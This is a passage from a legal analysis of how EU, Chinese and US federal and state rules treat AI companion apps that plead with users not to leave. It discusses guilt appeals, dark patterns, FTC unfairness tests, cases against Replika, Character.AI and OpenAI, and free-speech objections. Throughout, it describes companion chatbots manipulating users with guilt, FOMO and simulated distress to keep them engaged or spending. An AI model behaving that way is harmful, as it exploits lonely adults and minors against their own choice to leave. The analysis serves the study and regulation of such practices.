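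The guidelines' reason is ethically weak. Anyone can become poor, too, and that doesn't make poverty less of a vulnerability. The distinction makes more sense as a way to keep the ban narrow, since it would be alarming if every advertisement that played on a common feeling risked a fine this large.

### Guilt appeals in European consumer law

Older EU rules come close to banning open appeals to guilt. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and one of them is explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. The ban applies even if the statement is true and the trader hides nothing.

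This entry concerns buying, so it wouldn't cover a plea to keep chatting for free. It could cover a companion that says it will "stop existing" unless the user renews a subscription, if a court accepted the strained reading that the companion's existence is the trader's livelihood.

The directive's general ban on aggressive practices is more flexible. It covers undue influence, where a trader exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, which could include severe loneliness. The practice must also affect a "transactional decision", which under the Commission's 2021 guidance includes a decision to keep using a service. The ban doesn't require proof of significant harm, so it is a more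 practical route than the AI Act for an adult like Owen.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act won't affect companion apps for some time. How the act treats emotional pressure will depend partly on whether it defines dark patterns by their effect, as California does, or by whether they mislead.

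### China's rules on leaving a conversation

China has taken the most direct approach to regulating how AI companions treat users who try to leave. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them dependent. It also required providers to show a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers of emotional companionship had to offer an easy way to exit, could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and had to stop the service promptly when a user asked to exit by pressing a button or typing a keyword.

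Unlike the American bans, the draft's exit rule depends on what the user asks for instead of what the companion says. If Owen types "I'm going to bed", the service has to stop, regardless of whether Ivy would have replied with guilt, curiosity or an angry scene. The rule would therefore cover the FOMO appeal without anyone having to classify it, and it would protect adults. But it treats every goodbye as final, so it might end the story for a user who wanted a warm reply or whose character was only pretending to leave. A provider could also argue that a single plea doesn't obstruct anyone who can still close the app.

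### Deceptive practices and unfair practices

The United States has no federal law on companion AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. These are separate grounds, so an emotional appeal can be unfair without being deceptive.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This definition covers a firm that advertises a companion "who cares" and explains on a help page that it has no feelings, because the FTC has long held that small print doesn't correct a misleading headline. A fully disclosed appeal falls outside the definition because it corrects the false impression where and when it appears.

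Unfairness has three conditions, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994:

- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

This test does not depend on what the firm has hidden, so it fits an open appeal better, but the FTC would still have trouble meeting it. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency wrote that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A user's guilt is therefore not enough, though the agency also wrote that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The case would be stronger if a companion's pleas led users to spend money, as quarrels with a companion did for one of Chen and Hiniker's participants.

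The notice probably helps the firm on the second condition, since someone who knows about a harm can usually avoid it. The FTC could answer that knowledge doesn't help people who can't resist. Its 1980 statement mentions "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" and gives the example of selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer. The agency would have to show that lonely users of a companion app are comparably susceptible.

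On the third condition, the firm would need to show that the plea itself benefits users, and not just the app.

State legislatures can spare prosecutors some of this argument, as Washington's did by making any violation of its AI companion chatbot law an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act. Individuals can sue too, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). But the consumer protection act requires them to show an injury to their business or property, and lost sleep does not qualify. Oregon's law is broader and lets anyone with an "injury in fact" claim at least $1,000 per violation.

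### Complaints and cases so far

Legal actions against companion firms have mostly concerned deception, children and severe harm. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, alleging that it advertised deceptively and designed its companion to make users emotionally dependent. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. Such orders collect information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The Oregon Legislature noted the FTC's orders when it considered its own bill.

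Megan Garcia brought the best-known lawsuit after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google settled several cases about minors in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Because those cases settled, the courts did not rule on whether emotional pressure is unlawful when the user knows that the companion is an AI.

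In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Levy reports that the states accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. The new statutes make a similar distinction, protecting children from pressure and adults mainly from false beliefs.

### The rules applied to the labelled plea

Suppose the firm sends "Please don't go. I need you", with its full notice, to Owen and to Lena, who is 15. Both read the notice and believe it. For the table, suppose also that the firm knows their ages and gives any other notices the law requires, and that all the state laws are in force.

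| Rule | Owen, an adult | Lena, aged 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's HB 2225 | Allowed | Banned, as simulated distress or loneliness |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | Allowed | Banned, as an attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy |
| New York's two laws | Allowed | Banned, as an emotional appeal |
| California's SB 243 and Adam's Law | Allowed | Probably banned, for discouraging a break and claiming emotion |
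| FTC Act | Not deceptive, and unfair only if the injury is substantial and hard to avoid | The same test, but her age makes the injury harder to avoid |
| EU AI Act | Banned only if he can't resist it and significant harm is likely | Banned if it exploits her age and significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | Possibly an aggressive practice | More likely to be an aggressive practice |

Under the state laws, the notice makes almost no difference in Lena's case, and the plea in Owen's case is legal with or without the notice. Disclosure matters most under the general rules on consumer protection and manipulation, where it defeats a claim of deception and weakens the argument that Owen couldn't avoid the harm.

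### Are the bans too vague?

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected, while the bill was before the legislature, that the bill's definitions and requirements were vague. The libertarian think tank wanted objective requirements that firms could test, based on concrete product features. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* adds that both Washington and Oregon struggle to distinguish companion chatbots from customer service bots.

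This criticism is fair for some clauses. Washington bans "excessive praise" designed to foster attachment, and New York bans flattery, but people disagree about what separates flattery from encouragement. New York's ban on emotional appeals could cover a chatbot that writes "Please, I'm begging you, call your mum" to a teenager in danger. A cautious firm would make its chatbot colder in the conversations where warmth may help most.

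The clauses on goodbyes are much less vague. They apply only after the user has indicated that they want to leave, and they list what the companion may not do next. The coders in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues rarely disagreed about such replies, and a firm could run the same test on its own app. Some messages would still be hard to classify, such as "I'll miss you, sleep well", which might arouse a little sympathy. But the laws require only "reasonable measures", so an occasional borderline message shouldn't put a careful firm in breach.

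### Are they limits on free expression?

Bans also raise a constitutional problem in the United States that required notices mostly avoid. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, but it is much stricter about laws that restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that the state had not shown a direct link between the games and harm to minors. A companion firm could argue that a companion character that pleads with users is also fiction, and that the evidence of harm is no stronger.

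Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected them, but the judge was not prepared to accept this at that early stage. Even if the replies are speech, a farewell appeal differs from a violent game because the player chose the game's content, whereas the firm sends the appeal, for its own commercial benefit, to someone who has just asked to stop. A rule limited to that moment would not restrict the rest of the story. New York's ban is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it covers opinions and emotional appeals at any point in the conversation, including ones the user requested.

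Critics also worry that strict rules will deprive young people of a useful technology. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064. His veto message, reprinted by the California Legislature, called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned against rules that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". According to the California State Assembly, the American Innovators Network objected that a companion bill to Adam's Law would burden startups disproportionately, while the Children's Advocacy Institute objected that it didn't go far enough.

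IAPP's *A View from DC* remarks that such bills "seek to regulate loneliness". That is a reasonable worry about laws that limit how affectionate a companion may be. It applies less to a rule about goodbyes, which lets lonely people talk to a companion for as long as they like and only stops the firm from pressing them to stay once they have decided to leave. For adults, a legislature could meet much of the free-expression objection by letting those who enjoy dramatic goodbyes turn them on.
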